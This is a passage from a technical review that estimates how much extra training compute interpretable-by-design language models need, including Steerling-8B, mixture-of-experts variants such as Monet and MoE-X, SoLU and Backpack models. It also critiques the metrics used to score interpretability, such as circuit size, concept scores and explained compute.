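Ismail and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison of skills. They trained small, medium and large versions of both kinds of model, with and without the module, and tracked their average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The curves with and without the module almost overlapped, especially for the larger models. This is decent evidence against a penalty of 100, but benchmark averages are too coarse to distinguish a penalty of 1.2 from one of 2.

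The design in that comparison may also have been different. Ismail and colleagues describe a module that passes on only the known and unknown concepts, with no residual. The later experiment found that leaving out the residual did considerable harm. This may be because the later design saves parameters by building all the unknown concepts' vectors from the same 256 directions, which restricts what they can represent and leaves more for the residual to carry. The earlier post doesn't mention such a restriction. Either way, that post's "fixed tax" may not apply to Steerling-8B.

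### Why the lower irreducible loss is not credible

Taken literally, the lower irreducible losses for models with the module mean that, with enough compute, these models would reach losses that ordinary models never could. Madsen and colleagues consider the comparison within each pair valid because they measure loss the same way for both models. That removes one source of error, but the text is equally unpredictable for both models. The module also gives the finished model no information that an ordinary one lacks, since it calculates the concepts from h.

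The more likely cause is again the oversized module in the smallest models. If their losses are too high, the curve falls unusually fast at the start. Over a short range of compute, a fit can match this drop with either a steeper exponent or a lower floor. Because the fit had five parameters and no model's loss came close to the floor, the interval for the floor of diffusion models with the module runs from 0.14 to 2.47 nats. The lower end would mean that a perfect model could guess nearly every masked word correctly.

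For diffusion models, the estimate also depends on how one measures loss. The team compared four estimators on the same ordinary models and got floors from 1.91 to 3.35 nats, a spread twice as large as the supposed improvement from adding the module.

### Steerling-8B and its predicted loss

The curve with an irreducible loss term predicted 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, whose actual loss was 2.72. An error of 0.11 nats is fairly small for an extrapolation to about 250 times the largest compute budget in the sweep, and it suggests that models with a concept module scale predictably.

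In compute, the error is larger than it looks. With the fitted exponent of 0.072 and no irreducible loss, it is worth (2.72/2.61)^(1/0.072), or about 1.8 times the compute. But that exponent belongs to the straight-line fit, which predicted 2.25 nats. The curve that predicted 2.61 has a floor at 1.94 nats and is flatter at this point. Following the straight line back to the sweep's largest budget gives a loss of about 3.3 nats there. A curve that passes through that point and 2.61 nats, with its floor at 1.94, has an exponent of about 0.13. On this curve the error is worth about three times the compute:

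[(2.72 − 1.94)/(2.61 − 1.94)]^(1/0.13) ≈ 3

So the prediction may be off by a factor as large as the penalty we want to measure. The prediction came from other models that already had the module, so the factor-of-three shortfall can have many causes and isn't necessarily due to interpretability. Steerling-8B trained on a broader mixture of text than the small models, and for most of the run it used the masking schedule that turned out to be too aggressive. It also trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, far more than the models used to fit the curve, whose size and amount of training data were well balanced.

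Measuring the penalty at this size would require an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text. Guide Labs doesn't report training one, understandably, since it would have nearly doubled the cost of the project. Comparing two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one with a concept module and one without, would have been much cheaper. The team trained a series of models at that size to choose its settings, but all of them had a concept module.

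### Benchmark comparisons with other models

The best-known claim about Steerling-8B is that it scores within about 10 per cent of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The models also differ in data and training methods, which can easily affect scores more than the module does, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the module increases or reduces the compute needed, or by how much.

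| Model before fine-tuning | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

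The figure of 10 per cent comes from comparing Steerling-8B's score of 51.6 with the other models' mean of 57.8. Those models' scores vary widely, even at similar compute. Three of them used about twice Steerling-8B's compute, and their averages range from 48.2 to 61.8. LLaMA3 used about eight times as much compute as LLaDA and scored slightly lower. Compute explains so little of the variation that a compute penalty cannot sensibly be inferred from the scores. A comparison with LLaMA2 would suggest a penalty below one half, and a comparison with LLaDA would suggest a substantial one.

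LLaDA is probably the most relevant comparison for Steerling-8B, because both are masked diffusion models of about the same size. LLaDA scored ten points higher with about twice the compute. Madsen and colleagues write that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained at comparable budgets, which is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA.

Even Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on one test, GSM8K, where it scored 44.4 per cent against 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. Without that test, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek are both slightly ahead of Steerling-8B. Most of Steerling-8B's score on GSM8K came from the mathematical text in its additional training stage, which any developer could have used with or without a concept module.

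The gap was wider after supervised fine-tuning. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent, compared with a mean of 45.4 for five tuned models. LLaDA, whose tuning recipe the team largely followed, averaged 54.7. This comparison can't isolate the module's effect either, but it shows that the 10 per cent figure applies to one stage of training and one selection of tests. Guide Labs stopped after fine-tuning, so the effect of reinforcement learning on the gap is unknown.

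All of these measurements come from people with a commercial interest in the result. Guide Labs offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity, whose appeal depends largely on the compute penalty being small. The company has published the model's weights, so outsiders can check its benchmark scores and test the effect of removing the residual. They can't measure the compute penalty from one model's weights, because that requires training models with and without the module on the same text, ideally with separate tuning for each. A university group could do this at the lower end of the sweep, where each run uses about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly a day on a single A100 at the speed Guide Labs reports.

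## Modular models and other architectures built to be readable

A model is *modular* if its parts have separable functions, so that changing or removing one part affects one function and leaves the others mostly intact. Interpretability also requires that a person can understand what the parts do. Suppose a model's ability to use French is stored entirely in one block of weights. Deleting the block would remove that ability and nothing else, but the block could be as hard to read as any other neural network. This separation would still help someone investigating why the model mistranslated a French sentence, because they could ignore the rest of the model.

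Some modular models have parts simple enough to read. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) combines shallow decision trees, which a person can follow from top to bottom, with two other simple kinds of classifier. A linear formula sets how much weight each classifier gets for a given case. Classifiers this simple can't write text, so modular language models use neural networks as their parts. Whether anyone can understand those networks is an empirical question.

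### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one block of a transformer with N smaller networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Here g is zero for every expert that the router didn't choose. OLMoE, an openly released model of this kind, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses about 1.3 billion for any one token. Training compute depends mainly on the number of parameters used per token, while memory use depends mainly on the total number.

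Mixtures of experts usually need less compute than dense models to reach the same loss. The estimates mentioned earlier put this gain at 2-fold to 20-fold, which corresponds to penalties of 0.5 to 0.05 relative to a dense transformer. Developers adopted the design because it is efficient, so it belongs in the unconstrained baseline, and the gain doesn't show that interpretability saves compute. If an ordinary mixture of experts is readable enough for someone's purposes, there is no penalty, but it is difficult to say how readable these models are.

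In theory, a router should reduce superposition, because concepts that go to different experts can't interfere with one another. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using toy networks that are trained to squeeze 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They compared a dense network with mixtures that had the same total number of weights but divided the 20 numbers among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it packed into each dimension.

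The dense network had a lower loss than every mixture, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The abstract's suggestion that mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" is therefore slightly overstated. But the mixtures used only a fifth to a quarter of their experts on each input, so a comparison at equal compute would have been more favorable to them. Calculating a penalty would require networks of several sizes, and a penalty measured on artificial features would be weak evidence about language.

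Even in these toy networks, many experts were not cleanly specialised. Of 1,000 experts in 100 somewhat larger networks, 461 did not represent any feature without superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues show that a mixture of experts could in principle eliminate superposition by giving every possible combination of active features its own expert. If at most 5 of 100 features are active at once, that would take about 75 million experts, which shifts the burden from compute to memory.

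### What the experts in real models do

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They took 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text, and tried to detect each one from the activity of a single neuron. This worked much better with neurons inside experts than with neurons in dense models. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. OLMoE also did better than a dense model from the same family with about the same total number of parameters, so its advantage doesn't come just from size.

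The method may favour the experts, however, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a detector that always answers "yes" scores 0.95. The experts' scores may therefore partly reflect how the router sorted the tokens.

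They then treated whole experts as the unit to explain. A language model read the 20 texts on which an expert had the most effect and wrote a one-sentence description of what the expert does. A second run of the same model used the description to pick out other texts that activated the expert. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues patent documents, and a third completes the rules of role-playing games. Because the descriptions are based on the texts with the strongest effects, they may miss what an expert does on other texts, and Herbst and colleagues recommend treating them as tentative summaries.

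They also suggest that even sparser mixtures could be transparent by design and eliminate the "interpretability tax", but the evidence doesn't establish this. Someone who knows that an expert closes brackets knows when that expert matters, but not how it selects which bracket to close. Experts are also only part of a transformer.

Other researchers have found less specialisation in OLMoE. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, counted an expert as specialised in a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for that subject as for any other. By this standard, OLMoE had no specialised experts in any of 14 subjects, including biology and law. Both findings can be right, because an expert can specialise in a task that is useful in every subject, such as closing brackets. But without subject specialists, nobody can remove OLMoE's knowledge of chemistry by deleting a few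 experts.

Single experts may also be the wrong unit to interpret. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) locates single meanings in the paths that tokens take through the experts, and *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) also focuses on routing. If paths are the right unit, there is much more to read. A model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers has 1,024 experts but about 10^29 possible paths, even if each token uses only one expert per layer, though most of these paths would never occur.

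### Monet

Park and colleagues blame the lack of specialisation on having too few experts, each of which has to cover many unrelated topics. Simply adding more takes too much memory. They calculate that giving every layer a million tiny experts would add 103 billion parameters to a model that uses 1.3 billion at a time.

Monet builds each expert from two halves. The horizontal version stores 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves in each layer, and any bottom half can combine with any top half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The vertical version splits each expert into left and right halves instead. In both versions, the layer computes every half for every token and uses the router's scores to suppress the halves the router didn't select, so Monet loses the compute savings that make ordinary mixture-of-experts models attractive.

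In return, it is considerably more modular. Park and colleagues deleted the experts specialised in Python from a version trained on code. The share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the share for five other languages fell by only 1.1 points on average. They had to delete 57,162 experts, or 3.6 per cent of the total, and a function spread over that many experts can be removed without understanding any of them.

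Monet's developers trained ordinary Llama-style models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings, so it is possible to estimate a compute penalty. On eight multiple-choice tests, the vertical Monet with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 47.8 per cent. The ordinary models averaged 46.3 per cent with 770 million parameters and 48.4 per cent with 1.3 billion. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, an ordinary model would need about 1.12 billion parameters to score 47.8. Monet also takes 8 per cent more operations than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Since all the models saw the same amount of text, training compute is roughly proportional to size, and

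penalty ≈ 1.08 × 1.3/1.12 ≈ 1.3

The same calculation for the 4.1-billion-parameter model gives a penalty of about 1.4, assuming the same 8 per cent overhead. With five worked examples in each prompt, the estimates are 1.3 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The horizontal version has larger penalties, about 1.8 to 2.2. An estimate for the smallest Monet models would require extrapolation because they score below every baseline on most of these comparisons.

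These estimates are rough. An error of half a point in Monet's average changes the penalty by 10 to 16 per cent, so the apparent growth from 1.3 to 1.6 could be noise. Losses for the same models would give a more precise estimate.

The choice of baseline matters more. After 100 billion tokens, OLMoE averaged 50.2 per cent on the same tests. To match that score, an ordinary dense model would need about 2.2 billion parameters. OLMoE uses 1.3 billion per token, so its penalty relative to dense models is about 0.6. The vertical Monet would need about 3 billion parameters to match it, or roughly 2.4 times OLMoE's compute. This isn't a controlled comparison, because OLMoE trained on different text and continued to 5,000 billion tokens, but it suggests that a penalty of 1.3 is too low if the alternative is a good mixture of experts.

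### MoE-X

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) note that a mixture of experts is mathematically the same as one very wide layer with most neurons switched off. They expected wide layers with few active neurons to be easier to read, so they designed MoE-X to have fewer active neurons than an ordinary mixture of experts. Its experts use ReLU, an activation function that sets every negative input to zero. Its router uses each expert's weights to estimate how many neurons a token would activate, and favors the experts with the fewest. With ReLU, about 166 neurons in a layer are active at a time, compared with about 4,091 under the usual activation function.

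The models were trained on records of chess games, where it is easy to check whether a neuron represents a fact about the board. The board is described by 768 possible facts of the form "a white knight is on this square". *Coverage* is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each fact, averaged over all the facts. *Reconstruction* measures how well the reliable neurons together recover the whole board. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

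| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, similar to GPT-2 | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet is easy to take apart, but by these measures it is less readable than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't function independently because they share halves with one another. Chess is a narrow test, and Yang and colleagues are promoting a rival design, but the result illustrates that a model can be very modular without being easy to interpret.

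MoE-X has the best scores partly because it had more training. It started from the weights of a trained dense model, whereas the dense model in the table had only its original training. When MoE-X was trained from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, lower than the 0.674 of a dense model that continued training. Yang and colleagues argue that starting from scratch is unfair to MoE-X, because each token trains only two of its eight experts. They may be right, but a compute penalty for MoE-X has to include the training of the dense model it started from. They don't report losses for this comparison, and they give the number of training steps as 60,000 in the text but 600,000 in the appendix.

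The small MoE-X had a *perplexity* (e raised to the power of the loss) of 19.42 on one collection of web pages, which is a loss of 2.97 nats. Dense models with 124 and 354 million parameters had losses of 3.13 and 2.84 nats. By interpolation, a dense model would need about 226 million parameters to match MoE-X, which uses 180 million per token. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the penalty is 180/226, or about 0.8. If this MoE-X also started from the trained 124-million-parameter model, the penalty is (180 + 124)/226, or about 1.3.

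MoE-X did worse on these web pages than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size when both were small (19.42 against 18.36), and better when both were medium (14.78 against 15.43). Each model was run only once, so we can't tell whether MoE-X's changes to the experts and router increase the compute needed for the same performance.

### Deciding in advance which part learns what

A developer can also make a model modular by controlling which data each part learns from. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training. To confine medical knowledge to one region of a network, for example, a developer would block the gradients from medical texts in every other region. The mask doesn't alter the model's prediction at that step and adds few operations. Any penalty would come mainly from slower learning, since each weight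 learns from less of the text.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) separates experts by data source so that organizations such as hospitals and companies can contribute to a model without handing over their records, and can withdraw their data later. Measuring the capability lost to this kind of modularity requires a comparison with a model trained on the pooled data using the same total compute.

Both methods let people know where a part's knowledge came from, which is useful for removing that knowledge or restricting access to it. Neither method makes a network readable without further work, because people still don't know how the part uses what it learned.

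### Softmax linear units and Backpack models

Two earlier designs changed the architecture without dividing it into experts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function of a transformer with one that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four inputs are 1, every output is 0.25. This leaves a concept almost unchanged if it has its own neuron but makes it much weaker if it is spread over many. Anthropic, where the team worked, announced that this made a substantially larger share of neurons understandable at "little to no cost to ML performance", which would mean a penalty close to one.

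But the new function alone harmed performance, according to the forum summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. The team recovered the loss by adding a normalisation step, which can amplify small outputs again and so allow concepts to be spread across neurons. Elhage and colleagues warned that the design might make some features readable by hiding others more deeply. *Interpretability Isn't Free*, a forum essay, objects that requiring the same loss from the modified network amounts to expecting interpretability without giving up any performance. In Yang and colleagues' later chess test, softmax linear units had the highest loss of all the designs, 0.216, and a reconstruction score of 0.343, well below the ordinary dense model's 0.608. Converting that gap in loss into compute would require a scaling law for chess.

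In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), John Hewitt and colleagues introduced a model that learns several *sense vectors*, usually 16, for each word in its vocabulary. These vectors don't depend on context. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. Because the prediction depends on a sum, a person can see how much each sense of each word contributed, much as with the named concepts in Steerling-8B. However, an ordinary transformer calculates the weights, and it is no easier to interpret than other transformers. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) later applied the design to Chinese characters.

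The three Backpack models have 40, 100 and 170 million parameters and contain transformers with 30, 70 and 124 million. If the largest Backpack matches the loss of its transformer trained alone on the same text, its training compute penalty is about 170/124, or 1.4, assuming operations grow in proportion to parameters. The penalty should be lower for inference, because a developer can compute the sense vectors once and store them.

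The table leaves out gradient routing and FlexOlmo because they control where a model learns rather than how readable it is. Penalties are relative to dense models.

| Design | Scale tested | Reported cost | Can a penalty be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy mixtures of experts | 20 hidden dimensions | Loss 0.03 to 0.08 higher at equal total size | No, it needs several sizes and a realistic task |
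| OLMoE | 1.3 billion active parameters, 6.9 billion in total | None; it scores higher than a dense model of the same active size | About 0.6, but the training text differs |
| Monet, vertical | 0.85 to 4.1 billion parameters | 0.6 to 1.7 points on eight tests | About 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.85 to 4.1 billion parameters | 1.7 to 3.2 points on eight tests | About 1.8 to 2.2 |
| MoE-X | 180 and 555 million active parameters | None relative to smaller dense models | About 0.8, or 1.3 if it includes a dense starting model |
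| Softmax linear units | Eight-layer chess model, in Yang and colleagues' test | Loss of 0.216 against 0.213 | No, it needs a scaling law for chess |
| Backpack | 40 to 170 million parameters | 33 to 43 per cent more parameters | About 1.4 for the largest, if it only matches the loss of the transformer inside it |

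## Scores computed from the model: circuit size, concept use and explained compute

A compute penalty applies at some level of interpretability s, so measuring the penalty requires a way to score s. OpenAI's team counts the connections in circuits, Guide Labs measures how its models use their concepts, and other researchers have language models explain single neurons or weights. A program can calculate all of these scores without a person reading the model, which makes them practical for hundreds of training runs. But each score can improve without the model becoming any easier to understand.

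### Circuit size

Gao and colleagues, who developed weight-sparse transformers, wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that can still do it. A circuit's *nodes* are neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its *edges* are the nonzero weights that connect the nodes. The score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks, and lower is better.

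To find a circuit, a program gives every node a mask that either keeps the node or removes it by *mean ablation*, which freezes its activity at its average over the training text. The program adjusts the masks to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for every node it keeps. It then searches for the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.

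The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar at every target loss. When the team removed only the circuit, the model did much worse on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting edges may account for part of the difference. In a dense model, where nearly every weight is nonzero, 20 nodes that read from 20 others have about 400 edges. If only 5 per cent of those weights are nonzero, the same 40 nodes have about 20 edges. Drori's partial replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

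The size of the dense model's circuit in this comparison may also depend on which units a researcher counts and how they trace the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's.

The score is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, since the search may miss a smaller one. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to tune the search, and the early rounds gave poor results. A developer who searched harder in the sparse model than in the dense one would exaggerate the difference in circuit size.

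The geometric mean stops one large circuit from dominating the score. Circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary mean of 505. However, halving either circuit improves the score by the same amount, even though halving the small one leaves a reader with only 5 fewer edges to examine and halving the large one leaves 500 fewer.

A small circuit may still be hard to find in the whole network. The team's diagram of how a model closes nested brackets has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The channels in that diagram have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components the team left out have another 1,217. The team expects this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. Even with examples, the team took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits by hand.

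### Circuits that work differently from the model

Mean ablation is a lenient test of whether a node is irrelevant. *Causal scrubbing* is stricter. If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them must not change the model's performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activity with any value it takes on ordinary text must not change performance either.

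Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits meet the first condition only for some tasks, and that even the second was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They think the difference is tolerable because pushing a model outside its normal range should usually hurt its performance, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is.

Drori's experiments give some reason to doubt this. In one, the pruning program had to find a circuit that predicted "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy. The model had never learned anything like this nonsense task, but the program still found a circuit that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "she" or "he".

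Some nodes also changed their function after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attended back to the name in a sentence spread its attention evenly over all the words. That circuit worked only because the remaining channels happened to respond to names.

Drori also pruned one model 100 times, using sentences that mention two people of opposite genders and end with a pronoun referring to the first. Seventy-seven runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun that didn't match the second person, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right, so a researcher who read one of these circuits would have learned a rule that the model doesn't follow.

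These results mostly come from *zero ablation*, which sets removed nodes to zero. Drori chose it because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits is therefore indirect, but this example shows how choosing a method for its score can make the explanations worse.

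A commenter on Drori's post suggests that pruning goes wrong because, in a large network, the program can select nodes for removal whose missing effects add up to the right answer. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to actually remove, and accepting a circuit only if it works for the worst choice. This test would probably make circuits larger in both sparse and dense models. It is not known whether the sparse circuits would still be 16 times smaller, and Drori proposes testing this.

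### Small circuits and on/off features

Circuit size measures how many parts need explaining but not how much there is to explain about each part. For a neuron that is either on or off, a person only needs to explain when it is on, but if its activation strength also carries information, they have to explain that too. In the circuit for nested brackets, for example, the activation strength of one channel records how deeply the current list is nested.

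Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and calculated the resulting task loss. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but generally had higher loss after this change. This may be because a model with few connections has to send more information along each one. Adding more zero weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed tended to reduce both circuit size and this loss, although the loss results were very noisy.

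Because of this conflict, the compute penalty depends on which score is used as s. Suppose one sparse model keeps 0.1 per cent of its weights and another of the same size keeps 1 per cent. The first has smaller circuits, but the second has a lower loss and features that are easier to reduce to on or off. If s is circuit size, the first model may be the only one that meets the required level, and the penalty is high. If s is the loss with on/off features, the second model may meet the required level with less compute.

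Neither score fully measures readability. The team found nodes that take three values, one each for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. These nodes fail the on/off test but are easy to understand.

### Four measures of a concept module

Guide Labs' models split the transformer's final internal state h into a vector k from the known concepts, a vector u from the unknown concepts and a residual ε. Madsen and colleagues use four scores to measure how well this works. They calculate three of them on text that the model didn't train on. The fourth, known concept alignment, needs only the model's weights and a language model as judge.

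*Concept loss* measures how well the model recognises the known concepts in a passage. It is the average, over all 33,732 concepts, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer (present or absent). Steerling-8B scored about 0.002.

That number is hard to judge because any given passage contains very few of the concepts. Suppose passages have seven labels on average and all concepts are equally common. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 7 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. If some concepts are more common than others, a program that knew only their frequencies would do better. The improvement over such a baseline is therefore more useful than the score itself. The labels also come from another model, so a perfect score would mean matching that model's labels, including its mistakes.

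*Concept independence loss* measures the overlap between the known and unknown vectors:

independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

Φ and Ψ contain the known and unknown vectors for M tokens, after subtracting their averages, d is the length of each vector, and the double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. A lower score is better. Madsen and colleagues chose a measure of linear overlap because the known and unknown vectors add up linearly to produce the prediction. If the two vectors carry the same information, a person can't tell which one to attribute the prediction to.

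Scores are difficult to compare because they depend on the size of the vectors and can depend on the model's width. Halving every unknown vector divides the score by four, even if the known and unknown concepts are as strongly correlated as before. To see the effect of width, suppose each number in u has the same covariance c with the matching number in k and none with the others. The overlap then contributes (M − 1)c²/d to the score, so doubling the width halves this contribution even though the individual concepts are no clearer.

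*Concept contribution* is the fraction of a prediction that comes from the concepts instead of the residual. For an output token y with weights W_y in the final layer, it is

contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the earlier example, the word "penalty" had a logit of 6.0, of which the known concepts contributed 3.0, the unknown concepts 2.0 and the residual 1.0. The contribution from concepts is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876 after the training stage that followed pretraining.

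Removing the residual raises this score to 1.0 by construction, but the version trained without one was clearly less capable, so a perfect score would have come with a higher compute penalty. A developer could also score 1.0 with thousands of unknown concepts that nobody can name, since the formula counts known and unknown concepts alike.

The residual can also determine the prediction when the concepts' contribution is close to one. Suppose the concepts add 8 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", while the residual adds 1 to "cat" and subtracts 1 from "dog". The contribution is 8/9, or 0.89, for each word, but the model ranks "cat" above "dog" entirely because of the residual. Measuring contributions to the difference between the two logits would reveal the residual's effect. The score also uses absolute values, so known and unknown concepts that cancel each other still count towards it.

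*Known concept alignment* measures whether a concept's vector promotes words that fit its name. A program lists the tokens whose logits the vector raises most, and a language model rates how well they match the concept's label and description, from 1 to 5. The score is the average over a random sample of known concepts, and Steerling-8B's was 3.77. Of the four scores, this one is closest to what people usually mean by understanding a concept, but it doesn't test whether the concept becomes active in the right passages. It also suits concepts with a characteristic vocabulary, such as Mediterranean cuisine, better than concepts with almost none, such as sarcasm.

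### How the concept scores change with size and data

All four scores improved with training compute in both next-token and diffusion models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents this as reversing the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. However, the scores measure only the concept module. The transformer that produces h also grows with scale and remains as opaque as before.

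Madsen and colleagues fitted two formulas to each score. One predicts the score from total compute, and the other from the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately. In both, the score approaches a limit as scale increases. The second formula fits much better, explaining 62 to 94 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 49 to 75 per cent for the first. The table gives both formulas' predictions for Steerling-8B, based on the smaller diffusion models.

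| Score | Improves mainly with | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Model size | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Model size | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Contribution (higher is better) | Both | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | Training text | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

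For a fixed budget, a larger model trained on less text should recognise concepts better and separate them more cleanly, while a smaller model trained on more text should have better alignment. No division of the budget is best for all four scores, and the division with the lowest loss is a compromise between them. A developer who needs high alignment may therefore have to train a model that is too small for its compute budget, and the compute penalty should include the capability lost that way. Larger models' better independence scores may come partly from dividing by the squared width.

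Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B's independence loss was better than predicted. That is true of the prediction from compute alone, but the loss was about 2.5 times worse than the prediction from the formula that fits the small models better. The two formulas disagree so much that neither reliably predicts this score at 8 billion parameters.

The fitted limits are also poorly determined. Several equal the best value the score can take, such as zero for independence loss or 5 for alignment. The fitting program was capped at these values, so they show only that the scores had not yet levelled off enough to estimate a limit. For diffusion models, the limit for alignment is 3.92 under one formula and 5 under the other. The second formula puts the limit for contribution at 0.864, slightly below what Steerling-8B achieved.

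Good scores also didn't guarantee that the team could steer the model through its concepts. Three of the four scores drifted only modestly during pretraining, but steering a late checkpoint this way didn't work reliably.

### Explained compute

Explained compute expresses the quality of an explanation in the same unit as capability. A researcher replaces part of a model's activity with a simpler reconstruction and uses a scaling law to convert the resulting loss into training compute:

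explained compute = compute for an ordinary model with the reconstruction's loss / compute used to train the original model

The best-known value is the 10 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2024. It comes from one autoencoder, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, and GPT-4 was released in 2023, so the figure may not be the method's current limit.

The same autoencoder could also score 98.2 per cent on the usual fidelity measure. Under the invented scaling law from earlier, with E = 1.9, A = 1.6 and g = 0.15, a model trained with 10,000 units of compute has a loss of 2.3 nats, and one trained with 1,000 units has a loss of about 2.465. If the reconstruction raises the first model's loss to 2.465, its explained compute is 10 per cent. The fidelity measure compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activity to zero. Zeroing the activity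 might leave the model guessing at random among 100,000 tokens, with a loss of 11.5 nats, an increase of 9.2. The reconstruction adds only 0.165 nats, so it avoids 98.2 per cent of that increase.

The reciprocal of explained compute resembles a compute penalty. If a reconstruction explains 10 per cent of the compute, replacing the original activity with it wastes as much compute as training a design with a penalty of 10. This allows a rough comparison between post-hoc explanations and interpretable-by-design models. But 10 per cent explained compute doesn't mean that people understand a tenth of GPT-4 or could build a readable model with a tenth of its ability.

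Explained compute measures how accurate the reconstruction is, but not whether anyone can interpret it. In an extreme example from Gao and colleagues, an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible state of the model. It would reconstruct each state perfectly with a single feature, so its explained compute would be 100 per cent, but the features would have no useful structure.

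The score also omits much of the model. The team replaced the activity at a single layer, about five-sixths of the way through the network, and left the computation before and after it unchanged. Replacing several layers at once would probably increase the loss. Larger models needed larger autoencoders for the same accuracy, so explained compute could fall over time if autoencoders didn't grow fast enough. The score also excludes the compute used to train the autoencoder.

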